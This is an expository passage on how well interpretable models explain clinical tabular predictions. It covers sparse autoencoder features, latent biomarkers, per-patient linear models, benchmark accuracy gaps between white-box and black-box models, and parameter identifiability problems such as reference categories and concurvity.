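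To name each feature, the researchers collect the training cases that activate it strongly, then use a rule-learning program to search for a short rule that describes them. They accept only rules with no false matches and keep the one that covers the most cases.

The dataset in this example contains census records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. One feature is described by the rule "not married, education level below 13 on the dataset's scale, and capital gains of at most $8,028". Of the 15,294 people who strongly activate this feature, 11,625 (76%) fit the rule. The rule is wrong about the other 3,669. Some rules fit much worse. The rule "female, 18 or younger, working at most 24 hours a week" fits only 236 (24%) of its feature's 978 strong activators. The best rules that Elhadri and colleagues list for this dataset fit 82% of strong activators.

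The model calculates with the activations, not the rules, so if one of the 3,669 people asked why the feature had affected their score, an answer based on its name would be wrong. A true-or-false rule also can't show how strong an activation is, and even weak activations enter the sum. Rudin's argument about explanations therefore applies to the names, even though the weighted sum is exact. Coverage is a useful first check on a name, but a stricter test would replace every activation with its rule and measure how much the predictions changed.

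Choosing only the strongest activators can make the rules fit better, but for fewer features. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert found this when they raised the threshold on the census data in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), an earlier version of the work. The later version reports no consistent pattern across datasets.

The number of features is another difficulty. An average prediction involves about 29 strongly active features on the census data and 115 on a forestry dataset. Each rule has at most three conditions, but many overlap. Three of the census features describe unmarried people with limited education who are under 38, under 35 and under 32, so an unmarried 25-year-old with limited education matches all three. Each weight applies to a whole feature, so finding out what "unmarried" contributed would require going back through the network.

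### Sparse autoencoders on medical data

None of the seven datasets used to test XNNTab is medical. The best evidence that sparse autoencoders can find something useful in clinical encodings comes from *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which used abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. Separate neural networks encoded the three kinds of data, and sparse autoencoders split the encodings into 4,285 features. *Glyph* then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diseases that began one to four years after the scan. Of the 604,185 feature-disease pairs, 4,463 passed a threshold strict enough to account for the number of tests. These pairs involved 397 features, which an automated method then tried to describe in words.

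One feature, labelled as liver cirrhosis and varices (swollen veins), predicted later liver cancer. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds of cancer by 2.45 among the patients used for discovery, and by between 1.64 and 2.55 in three other groups of patients. Overall, 69% of the associations held up in one of these groups and 74% in another. The third group had too few laboratory results to test the features that depend on them, and 55% of the remaining associations held up there.

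Radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the imaging features that predicted disease. Learning an encoding has an advantage here over starting from named inputs, because a logistic regression can't have a coefficient for a finding that nobody recorded. But once an autoencoder has extracted such a feature, anyone can add it to a logistic regression as a new column with its own coefficient. Whether that model is interpretable then depends on whether the new input is itself intelligible, a question Lipton raises.

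Holland and colleagues caution that a label describes the findings associated with a feature but doesn't necessarily establish its precise clinical meaning. Some labels had to combine several distinct findings, and one widely predictive feature remained an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern". The researchers also report that their interpretations carried over to other hospitals. But a feature can keep predicting liver cancer in a new hospital even if its label is slightly wrong, so the reproduced associations are better evidence for the features than for their labels.

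Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a network trained on hospital records, represented as sequences of coded events. Some of the features made good clinical sense. The one that best predicted death responded mainly to high troponin, a sign of heart damage, and also to high white-cell counts. But when they trained the autoencoder three times from different random starting points, only 21% of the features in one layer recurred. A doctor who had learned to read one set of features would have to relearn most of them after retraining. The researchers advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

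They also measured how much information the translation lost. The table gives the AUC for predicting death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive-care records:

| Dataset | Original encoding | Autoencoder features | Counts of each event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV (one hospital) | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.864 |
| eICU (208 hospitals) | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.827 |

The last column is for a simple model that uses only how often each kind of event occurs in the record, so its parameters correspond to named inputs. It performed better than the autoencoder features on the first dataset and worse on the second. Translating the learned encoding back into named inputs barely reduced performance in one case, but in the other it reduced performance by more than the encoding had gained.

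The researchers also tested whether features behave as their labels suggest. The network had learned that warfarin, a blood thinner, raises INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. Switching off the features labelled as high INR should have weakened this link. In three of four experiments, it changed the link more than switching off random features did on average, though not always in the expected direction. The change was always within the range that random features produced.

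### Latent biomarkers

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues look for meaning directly in the coordinates of the encoding, without an autoencoder. They train a transformer (a network that relates every input to every other) to summarise each patient as a vector of 16 to 128 numbers. They then fit a small decision tree to these vectors to find rules that predict the outcome. One rule classifies a patient as diabetic if coordinate z₅ is above 0.44 and coordinate z₁₁ is at most −0.21. The researchers rank coordinates by how well each predicts the outcome on its own, and call those that appear in the best rules "latent biomarkers".

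To translate a rule, the method first estimates which measurements influence the coordinates in the rule. It does this in two ways. One multiplies the size of each measurement by the gradient, which is how much a coordinate changes when the measurement changes slightly. The other uses the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each input feeds into the summary. The method averages the two estimates, keeps the top five measurements and trains a second small tree on them to predict which patients fit the original rule. The diabetes rule becomes "glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index above 29.8", which a doctor can apply without the network.

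The next table compares the translated rules with the latent rules and with rules that a tree learned directly from the measurements. The score is the average of sensitivity (the share of true cases a rule catches) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly excludes), so random guessing scores about 0.5.

| Dataset | Direct rules | Latent rules | Translated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
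| Diabetes, Pima women | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.779 |
| Heart disease | 0.675 | 0.985 | 0.717 |
| Adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare nerve disease | 0.986 | 0.863 | 0.862 |
| Income, census data | 0.618 | 0.589 | 0.734 |
| Diabetes, US health survey | 0.532 | 0.549 | 0.758 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | 0.537 | 0.526 | 0.753 |

The translated rules beat the direct ones on five of the six datasets. The exception is the nerve disease dataset, where individual blood lipids already separate the patients almost perfectly.

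In the heart data, translating the latent rules back into named inputs lost most of what they had captured. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues think the encoding combined small effects from many measurements, which a rule with two conditions can't reproduce. They warn that the 0.985 may be partly luck, since the dataset has only 303 patients.

Of the 80 translated rules, 67 scored higher than the latent rule they were meant to express, and the translated rules typically applied to 15–40% of patients instead of 5–15%. A faithful translation would have picked out the same patients and got the same score, so these are new rules that the encoding helped to find. The researchers describe them as independently trained trees and test them separately. A hospital could reasonably use such a rule based on its own test results, but it would be using a small white-box model and would still not have interpreted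 the encoding.

The coordinates are also an unstable basis for rules. Training leaves an encoding's axes largely arbitrary because the encoding can be rotated, so a tree that splits on one coordinate at a time could find different rules after a rotation. The measurements behind the rules seem more stable. In the Pima data, glucose had the most influence at all four encoding sizes, usually followed by body mass index and age.

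Even an imperfect translation gives doctors something to check. One translated rule predicts heart disease in patients with a maximum heart rate above 149 and an ST depression of at most 1.4. ST depression is a change in the heart's electrical trace, and doctors normally worry when it is large during exercise, so the rule seems to be the wrong way round. A cardiologist could spot this at once in the translated rule, but not in the latent version, "z₁₂ ≤ 0.15 and z₁ > 0.33".

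### A separate linear model for each patient

Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka (2024), in *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data*, avoid naming the encoding at all. Their network takes in a patient's record and produces the coefficients of a linear model for that patient. For a yes/no outcome, the score can be written as

s(x) = w₀(x) + w₁(x)x₁ + w₂(x)x₂ + … + wₖ(x)xₖ

This looks like logistic regression, except that the coefficients and the intercept w₀ all depend on the whole record x. Input j contributes wⱼ(x)xⱼ, and the contributions plus the intercept add up exactly to the score. The researchers train the whole system at once, with a penalty on large coefficients. Across 35 datasets, the system's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a similar black-box network.

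A doctor can rely much less on a coefficient that changes from patient to patient than on a fixed one. Suppose the network produces the same numbers for the 80-year-old whose record wrongly lists diabetes as the invented logistic regression did: an intercept of −3.0, +0.7 for diabetes and +1.1 for age, which means a risk of 23%. With fixed coefficients, a doctor can cross out the 0.7 and get the correct risk of 13%. But the network may produce different coefficients for the corrected record, such as an intercept of −2.6 and +1.3 for age. The sum is then −1.3 and the risk 21%. So although the 0.7 was part of the first calculation, it doesn't measure how much the diabetes entry changed the result.

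Such a network is also harder to edit. The pneumonia researchers could remove the asthma effect by deleting one term, but the network could have a different asthma coefficient for each of their 14,199 patients. Setting all of these to zero might not remove the effect, because the network would still receive the asthma entry and could use it to change the other coefficients.

Any black box f can be written using this formula by setting every coefficient to zero and the intercept w₀(x) to f(x), so the formula alone doesn't guarantee that the coefficients explain anything. Whether they do depends on how the network was trained, and has to be tested.

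Kadra and colleagues reply that their network learns to give similar patients similar models. They demonstrate this on an artificial problem with two inputs and two crescent-shaped classes. They used the linear model produced for each case to classify the nearest cases from each class. It classified 84% of them correctly with 10 neighbours per class, and 77% with 100 or 200. So the coefficients for one case give some information about similar cases, but the model misclassifies about one in six of even the nearest ones.

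They also compared the contributions with post-hoc explanations on three artificial datasets. One measure was faithfulness, which is high when removing the inputs with the largest contributions changes the output most. When the true relationship was linear, their method scored 0.987 and Kernel SHAP, which estimates contributions by running a model many times with different inputs removed, scored 0.981. On non-linear data, their method scored 0.621 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.970. The coefficients were therefore least reliable on non-linear data, where logistic regression would also fail and a replacement for it would be most useful.

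Defenders could also argue that a fixed coefficient for diabetes, though simple, is wrong if diabetes is more dangerous for some patients than for others. This is a good reason to let the coefficient vary, but a weaker reason to let it vary with everything in the record, since a GAM with a pair term can make the effect of diabetes depend on age and show exactly how.

### Local models built from similar cases

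*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) introduces TICL³, which makes its final prediction with a linear model and keeps part of each coefficient fixed. As a guide, it uses a tabular foundation model, a pretrained network that can make predictions for a new table, given labelled examples from it, without further training.

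The network first gives every training case a predicted probability and an encoding, without seeing that case's own label. The researchers fit one linear model to these probabilities across the whole dataset. For each new case, they find the 400 training cases with the most similar encodings and fit a second linear model to the errors that the shared model makes on them, with more weight on the closest cases. Adding the two sets of coefficients gives the model for the new case:

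coefficient = shared coefficient + local correction

An input's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

A doctor could check the shared coefficients once, as in an ordinary regression, and then see how far the local corrections depart from them for a particular patient. But much of the accuracy depends on the corrections. On ten datasets, the shared model alone was right in 76.1% of cases, and the two together in 89.9%. The local model alone reached 90.2%, but in about a third of cases all its coefficients were zero, so it gave no explanation. The main benefit of adding the shared model was that every case got an explanation.

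Eisenberg and colleagues are unusually clear that the coefficients don't fully explain a prediction. The contributions add up to the linear score but not to the final probability, because the method cuts off scores below 0 or above 1 and rescales them. They also don't show how an input affected the encoding, the choice of similar cases or the fitting of the coefficients. An input with a coefficient of zero may still have changed the prediction by changing which cases the method used for comparison. A small change in a patient's record can also bring in different cases and abruptly change the explanation.

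A faster variant fits local models in advance and blends the nearest ones for each new case. On real data, all the coefficients for the predicted outcome were zero in 43.8% of cases. In those cases, the prediction depended only on which local models the encoding had selected and on their intercepts, much as in the black box written with zero coefficients.

The researchers also compared the main version of TICL³ with other methods on four artificial tasks, which they created so that they knew which inputs determined the outcome for each case. They let each method select as many inputs as were relevant. TICL³ had an average F1 score of 0.54, where 1 would mean it had selected exactly the right inputs. This was the best average among the interpretable methods compared, including the Explainable Boosting Machine, but the inputs selected using its coefficients were still often wrong.

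TICL³ also converts each category into a single number instead of using one-hot coding. A column for type of admission would get one coefficient, so no parameter would belong to "emergency". The researchers list this as a limitation and suggest handling categories directly in future versions.

### Checking encodings against the original measurements

TICL³ depends on the encoding to find similar cases, and hospitals may want to use encodings to find past patients who resemble a new one. An encoding that predicts well may still match patients poorly. A network trained to predict readmission could place patients with two different types of anaemia together if the two groups are equally likely to be readmitted.

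Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data*, propose a check that needs no information about outcomes. When the encoding has fewer numbers than the original record, the score combines four measures:

- the share of a patient's nearest neighbours in the original data who are still nearest neighbours in the encoding
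- whether patients who are close in the encoding were also close in the original data
- whether the distances between pairs of patients keep the same order
- how much the distances themselves change

For encodings longer than the record, they use a different set, which also checks whether the extra numbers are redundant. The score is a weighted average, with weights chosen separately for each dataset.

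They tested five neural networks and six standard methods on four sets of blood-count records, each covering between 364 and 30,000 patients. Encodings of intermediate size generally scored highest, and among those that compressed the data, encodings of 16 to 32 numbers usually worked best. No method scored highest on every dataset. On records from Iraqi hospitals, a network called TransTab scored more than twice as high as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear compression method. On the largest dataset, PCA scored about 40% higher than TransTab.

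A hospital can use the score to detect when an encoding fails to preserve the similarities between patients, but not to learn what any coordinate means. The score's standard is also debatable, because it treats patients as similar if their measurements are close, whether or not they have the same disease. If a network learned that two very different blood counts were signs of the same illness and placed those patients together, its score could fall, although finding such patterns is the main reason for using a learned encoding. The procedure adds to the problem by looking for weights that make the average score high, with a penalty for relying too much on one measure. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues have yet to test whether encodings with higher scores give better results in clinical use.

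## How much accuracy input-tied models give up

Translating a learned encoding back into named inputs usually loses something, so it is only worth doing if encodings predict better. On the pneumonia records, a GAM predicted at least as well as two black-box models built from trees. But that comparison dates from 2015, and black-box models for tabular data have improved a great deal since.

Two kinds of model now set the standard. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, add up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models, which TICL³ relies on, are networks pretrained on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe making artificial tables with a program that draws a random network of causes and effects, generates data from it and picks one column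 for the model to predict. The size of table these models can handle has grown quickly, from up to 10,000 cases to up to a million, according to *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026).

### The leaderboard in 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It scores each method by AUC for yes/no outcomes and by other error measures for outcomes with several categories or numerical values. It then converts the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A method rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of doing better on a given dataset. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

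The table shows some of the 99 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for October 2026. The last column compares each model's best version with the best method on each dataset, and gives the average reduction in error.

| Model | Rating, default settings | Rating, tuned and combined | Error reduction by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 861 | 988 | 34% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) | 1,192 | 1,254 | 21% |
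| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 | 17% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,957 | – | 4% |

These ratings imply that a tuned LightGBM beats a tuned EBM on about 71% of datasets, and that Kumo-Tabular beats the EBM on about 98%. The difference between 17% and 21% suggests that the EBM's losses to boosted trees are usually small. The newest foundation models, which hold the top ten places, lead the EBM by much more.

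The difference in accuracy varies widely around these averages. In the 2025 results, the EBM had an AUC of 0.840 on a diabetes dataset, against 0.832 for XGBoost, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests. On a dataset on aircraft wing noise, the EBM's typical error was 1.94 decibels, against 1.44 for XGBoost and 1.07 for TabPFN v2, an early foundation model. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be on a particular hospital's data.

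### How tuning creates or hides a gap

Most methods have settings that the developer chooses before training, such as how many trees to build or how many pair terms to allow. Erickson and colleagues tried one default and 200 random configurations of most models, including the EBM and LightGBM, then also combined the best configurations. LightGBM gained 227 points from this treatment and the EBM only 62. The result of a comparison between them therefore depends on which one the researchers tuned:

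| Settings | Share of datasets on which the EBM should win |
|---|---|
| EBM tuned, LightGBM default | 60% |
| Both default | 51% |
| Both tuned | 29% |
| EBM default, LightGBM tuned | 22% |

A researcher who favours white-box models could get the first result without falsifying anything, by spending more time on the preferred model. The tuned EBM may also be harder for a doctor to read than a single EBM. It combines many separate EBMs, and if the combination averages their probabilities, the result is no longer a single sum of curves on the log-odds scale.

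The same problem affects comparisons between white-box models. An earlier study found that IGANN, a GAM whose curves are small neural networks, could outperform the EBM, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM was often better. They attributed the disagreement to the earlier study's settings, which excluded pair terms from the EBM.

The best black-box model depends on the clinical data, and foundation models can work well without tuning. In *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability*, Brima and Atemkeng (2025) tuned XGBoost and other trainable models but ran two foundation models as published. The foundation models ranked highest on emergency records from a Boston hospital, while XGBoost led on intensive-care records from many US hospitals.

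### Which data favour which model

The benchmark by Billa and colleagues helps predict where simple models will struggle, but it can't measure the accuracy gap to black boxes because it compares only interpretable methods. It covers 216 datasets, 137 with a numerical outcome (regression) and 79 with a yes/no outcome (classification). The researchers allowed up to 50 tuning trials per setting and limited the size of some models to keep them readable.

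In regression, the EBM ranked first, but its scores did not differ significantly from those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula that fits the data. Linear models did worst when the relationships were curved, while symbolic regression did well on such data and on small samples. LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, ranked higher when there were few cases per input. When a single input was strongly correlated with the outcome, all the methods performed about equally well.

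There was no such order in classification. The EBM had a slight advantage, naive Bayes (a method that treats the inputs as independent within each class) did poorly, and the other methods' results overlapped. Logistic regression ranked higher when one input separated the two classes well by itself. Otherwise, the properties of a dataset were almost no help in predicting which method would do best, so the researchers recommend trying several.

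This contrast also appears in BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 datasets. According to the ratings that Cheng and colleagues list, a tuned linear model should beat an untuned XGBoost on about 43% of the classification datasets but only 23% of the regression datasets. Many clinical alarms predict a yes/no outcome, which makes them classification tasks, the easier case for a simple model.

### Reweighting a hospital's fall-risk score

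The Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool is a form with 18 yes/no items that nurses fill in every shift. Experts chose the points for each item, and patients whose total passes a cutoff count as being at moderate or high risk. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) used about 54,000 admissions to three hospitals to test how much better the same form could work with points learned from data.

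Their constrained score keeps the tool's cut-offs, allows no negative points and never gives a more severe level of age, medication or equipment fewer points than a milder one. They compared it with XGBoost, once on the 18 items alone and once with 22 further inputs from the patient's record:

| Model | AUC, 18 items | AUC, with further inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tool | 0.86 | – |
| Constrained score | 0.90 | 0.91 |
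| XGBoost | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Changing only the points closed more than half of the gap between the existing tool and XGBoost. The remaining 0.03 is partly due to restrictions other than input-tied parameters, because the constrained score also had to keep the fixed cut-offs and the order of the points. A GAM without these restrictions might have come closer to XGBoost, but the study didn't include one.

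The researchers labelled patients mainly by the care they received, because only 0.9% of admissions involved a fall and nurses had tried to protect the patients who seemed most likely to have one. Patients counted as high-risk if, for at least half of their stay, they received six or more targeted measures, such as bed alarms or constant observation, in each three-day period. Those who received at most one counted as low-risk, and the researchers left out most of the patients in between. The AUCs therefore mostly measure agreement with the decisions of nurses who already knew the existing score.

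This may explain the odd result that the constrained score gives no points for a fall in the previous six months, while the existing tool gives five. The constrained score also seems to have improved little on the existing tool for patients whose risk the nurses had missed. Of the 108 patients who fell despite a low-risk label, the existing tool put 15 in its top category and the constrained score with further inputs put 14 there. Of the 221 who fell and had a high-risk label, the number rose from 108 to 163. That improvement is uncertain, because the paper's text reports a much smaller gain at this cut-off than its table of patient counts does.

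The researchers then changed the number of measures that made a patient high-risk, from four to eight. In the constrained score, no item's share of the total points varied by more than 3 percentage points. In XGBoost, the importance of "requires assistance" with moving ranged from 11% to 35% of the total. The existing tool's points are fixed, so new labels can't alter them. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues conclude that the constrained score is more robust, but they measured importance differently in the two models, and stable points don't establish that accuracy is stable.

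### What a gap means in patients

A much larger study found almost no gap. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested ten models on a US health survey of 442,067 people, 5.68% of whom reported having had a heart attack. With 37 inputs, plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8405, the EBM and XGBoost each had 0.8430, and the best foundation model had 0.8440.

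The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Adding a diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often result from a heart problem, raised every model's AUC by about 0.05. That is more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. If a study gave these two inputs only to its black box, complexity would seem to have a large benefit.

AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a clinic has to choose one. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a threshold that detects about 85% of cases. Among 100,000 people like those in the survey, 5,680 would have had a heart attack and 94,320 would not. The EBM detected 84.8% of cases and correctly cleared 67.9% of the others, so it would find 4,817 cases and raise about 30,300 false alarms. XGBoost detected 84.7% and cleared the same share, so it would find about six fewer cases. Repeating the test with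 different random splits of the data changed the EBM's result by more than this difference.

A gap of 0.01 in AUC would matter more. If the scores of people with and without a heart attack follow bell curves of equal width, the less accurate model would miss about 80 more of the 5,680 cases for the same number of false alarms. With a gap of 0.03, as in the fall-risk study, it would miss about 250 more. Whether a readable model is worth the additional missed cases depends on what happens to those people and on how many errors doctors can catch because they can read the model.

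### The argument from many good models

Rudin gives a general reason to expect small accuracy gaps. For many datasets, a large number of different models are almost equally accurate. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one interpretable model.

The heart-attack survey fits this argument, but whether a simple model belongs to the set depends on how much accuracy one is willing to lose. The EBM qualifies with a tolerance of either 0.005 or 0.002 in AUC, while logistic regression qualifies only with the larger one.

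The set has to contain models that make different predictions. Size alone is not enough, since a network's embeddings can be rotated in infinitely many ways without changing its predictions. The set is more likely to contain models with different predictions when the outcome depends heavily on chance or on unrecorded facts, because no model can then be much more accurate than the others.

Some simple model must also make nearly the same predictions as one of the accurate models. If a point score gives nearly the same risks as an accurate network for almost every patient, its accuracy will be nearly the same too, and it will fall within the tolerance. This requires the inputs to carry most of the relevant information in a form that a few terms can use, as age and blood pressure often do.

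Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can be slow. Billa and colleagues report that a program that searches for the best small decision tree took about 100 times as long as the usual method, which chooses one split at a time. Equally accurate models may also rely on different inputs, which complicates explanation. The argument's prediction about accuracy gives developers a good reason to try simple models first, but they still have to test them on their own data.

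### Rewriting a black box as a sum of small terms

Paulo Lisboa, a researcher at Liverpool John Moores University, makes a stronger claim. Lisboa (2023), in *Open your black box classifier*, writes that an interpretable model can represent any black box that predicts class probabilities from a table, "without loss of performance". The method behind this claim, which Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2023), in *How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data*, describe, starts from a trained black box and splits its formula into terms that each use only a few inputs. The full split is

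F(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁₂…D(x₁, …, x_D)

where F is the black box's output, which we can take on the log-odds scale. One way to find the terms is by averaging. The constant f₀ is the average output. The term for one input is the average output at a given value of that input, minus f₀. The term for a pair is the average at given values of both inputs, minus f₀ and the two single terms.

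Take an invented black box with two yes/no inputs and equal numbers of patients in each group:

| Patient | Black box | Constant | Diabetes term | Age term | Pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3 | −2.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Diabetes only | −3 | −2.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 75 or over only | −2 | −2.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Both | −1 | −2.25 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

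In each row, the four terms add up exactly to the black box's output. With more inputs, the split stays exact only if it includes terms for combinations of three inputs, four inputs and so on. For the 46 inputs of the pneumonia data, that could mean trillions of terms. Keeping only the terms for one or two inputs leaves at most 1,081, plus the constant, and makes the model a GAM with pair terms. "Without loss" is therefore true only if the discarded terms add little or nothing to accuracy.

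In a constructed example, interactions among three inputs can account for all of a model's ability to separate patients by risk. Suppose three yes/no inputs are independent and each is present in half of patients. A black box gives log-odds of +2 when an odd number of them are present and −2 otherwise. If these risks are correct, its AUC is 0.88. But the average log-odds is zero whichever one or two inputs are held fixed, so the terms for single inputs and pairs are all zero. The rewritten model therefore gives everyone a risk of 50% and has an AUC of 0.5.

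Medical interactions are probably rarely this extreme. Suppose three drugs are dangerous only together, adding 4 to the log-odds of patients who take all three. If half of patients take each drug, independently of the others, the terms for one and two inputs add up to 3.5 for those patients and are wrong by 0.5 for everyone else. The approximation therefore shows small effects for patients who have none, but the group in danger still stands out.

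The loss in accuracy differs between real datasets. In the heart-attack survey, the EBM, which has the same form as Lisboa's rewritten models, had an AUC at most 0.001 below that of any black box. On a dataset on airline customer satisfaction, Erickson and colleagues report an AUC of 0.986 for the tuned EBM and 0.995 for LightGBM, with almost no variation between repeated tests. An EBM usually includes only some of the possible pairs of inputs, so a model with all of them might recover part of the difference. Still, the loss may not be zero, and a developer can measure it by running the black box and the rewritten model on the same new patients.

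## Whether the data determine each parameter's value

If many models are almost equally accurate, a readable one is probably among them. But several readable models may fit the same patient data equally well with different parameter values. A parameter is identifiable if the model's predictions on the data allow only one value for it. If it isn't identifiable, the value a doctor reads may come from a software default or a random starting point.

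### The reference category

Suppose a logistic regression has an intercept of −3.0 and adds 0 for people who have never smoked, 0.3 for former smokers and 0.8 for current smokers. If we subtract 0.3 from all three coefficients and add 0.3 to the intercept, every patient's risk stays the same, but the coefficients are now −0.3, 0 and 0.5.

One-hot coding with an intercept always leaves this freedom, so the modeller has to add a rule. According to *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018), common rules set one category (the reference category) to zero or make the coefficients add up to zero. Kowal and Lee (2026), in *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions*, prefer to make them average zero across the patients. If half the patients have never smoked, 30% are former smokers and 20% are current smokers, the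 rules give:

| Rule | Intercept | Never | Former | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" is the reference | −3.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "Former" is the reference | −2.70 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coefficients add up to zero | −2.63 | −0.37 | −0.07 | 0.43 |
| Coefficients average zero over patients | −2.75 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

The coefficient for former smokers can be positive, zero or negative, so a value of 0 does not mean that past smoking is harmless. But the differences between categories are the same in every row, so a doctor can safely compare former smokers with current ones.

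The choice of rule matters more when training includes a penalty on large coefficients, because it then affects the predictions too. The penalty pulls the estimate for every group towards the estimate for the reference group. Suppose it halves the coefficients and leaves the intercept alone. A current smoker's predicted risk is then 6.9% if "never" is the reference and 7.9% if "former" is. *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024) gives the example that, with White patients as the reference, the estimates for all other racial groups are biased towards the estimate for White patients. Reference categories are still the default in all major statistical software. Under Kowal and Lee's rule, the penalty pulls the estimates towards the average patient instead.

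When a model uses a reference category, adding an interaction can also change what a coefficient means. In a model without interactions, the coefficient for age applies to all patients. If the modeller lets the effect of age depend on smoking, with "never" as the reference, the age coefficient describes only patients who have never smoked. Under Kowal and Lee's rule, it remains an average over all patients, and its estimate barely changes.

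### Correlated inputs and concurvity

GAMs have a similar freedom. Adding 1 to the whole age curve and subtracting 1 from the whole blood-pressure curve changes no prediction. Centring each curve, as in the pneumonia model, removes this freedom by moving the curve's average into the intercept. The height of a curve then shows how a patient differs from the average patient in the training data. If a hospital with older patients centred the same age curve, the curve would keep its shape but be lower at every age.

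Centring doesn't help when the inputs carry overlapping information. The simplest case is collinearity, in which one input equals a weighted sum of others. Suppose a patient's record lists heart failure in two columns, one from the admission notes and one from the list of long-term conditions, and the two always agree. Coefficients of 0.8 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.8 and −2.0. With the last pair, heart failure in the second column appears to protect the patient.

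Concurvity extends this problem to curves. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, it occurs when there are functions h for which

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ≠ᵢ hⱼ(xⱼ)

The modeller can then add any multiple of hᵢ to the curve for input i and subtract the same multiple of each hⱼ from the other curves, and the total barely changes. This can happen even when the inputs have no linear correlation. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ follows a bell curve around zero and x₂ is the absolute value of x₁. Their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for x₁ can replace a straight line for x₂.

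More flexible curves allow more such replacements, so GAMs built from neural networks are especially vulnerable. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that when one term is a deep network, simply estimating it together with the others does not give a trustworthy result.

### Two sets of inputs that predict almost equally well

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the problem on artificial data, for which they know the true formula. X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and the rest follow from them:

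- X₄ = X₂³ + X₃² + noise
- X₅ = X₃² + noise
- X₆ = X₂² + X₄² + noise
- X₇ = X₁X₂ + noise
- Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + larger noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the inputs and 0.5 for the outcome, Y. Only X₁, X₅ and X₆ appear in the formula for Y. The researchers trained GAMs with neural-network curves on three sets of inputs, five times each:

| Inputs | Typical error on new data | Standard deviation across runs |
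|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.528 | 0.012 |
| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

Replacing X₅ with X₃ raises the model's error by only 0.011, about as much as the error varies between runs. X₅ is almost exactly X₃², so X₅³ is almost exactly X₃⁶, which a curve for X₃ can represent. Even with unlimited data, the substitution would raise the lowest possible error only from 0.500 to about 0.5025.

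A reader would draw different conclusions from the two models, because one has a curve for X₅ and gives X₃ no role, while the other does the opposite. If X₃ were alcohol intake and X₅ a liver enzyme, a hospital using one model might decide to ask patients about drinking, while a hospital using the other might decide to order a blood test. The curves should also differ in shape. X₃⁶ stays below 0.02 until X₃ reaches 0.5, so a reader could easily see a threshold that the formula for Y doesn't contain.

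The problem doesn't affect every curve. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, fitted additive models to California house prices using four very different methods, three based on neural networks and one on small trees. The curves matched wherever data were plentiful and differed mainly at extreme values, where data were scarce. Di Cecco takes this as evidence that the data largely determine the curves, but warns that for strongly correlated inputs, such as the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms, the curves may match partly because all four methods favour smooth ones.

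Siems and colleagues trained one type of GAM 60 times on the same housing data, changing only the random starting point. The importance of strongly correlated inputs varied considerably between runs, and the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. Median income, which had little correlation with the other inputs, had a stable curve in both studies. A reader therefore needs to know how strongly an input is correlated with the others before relying on its curve.

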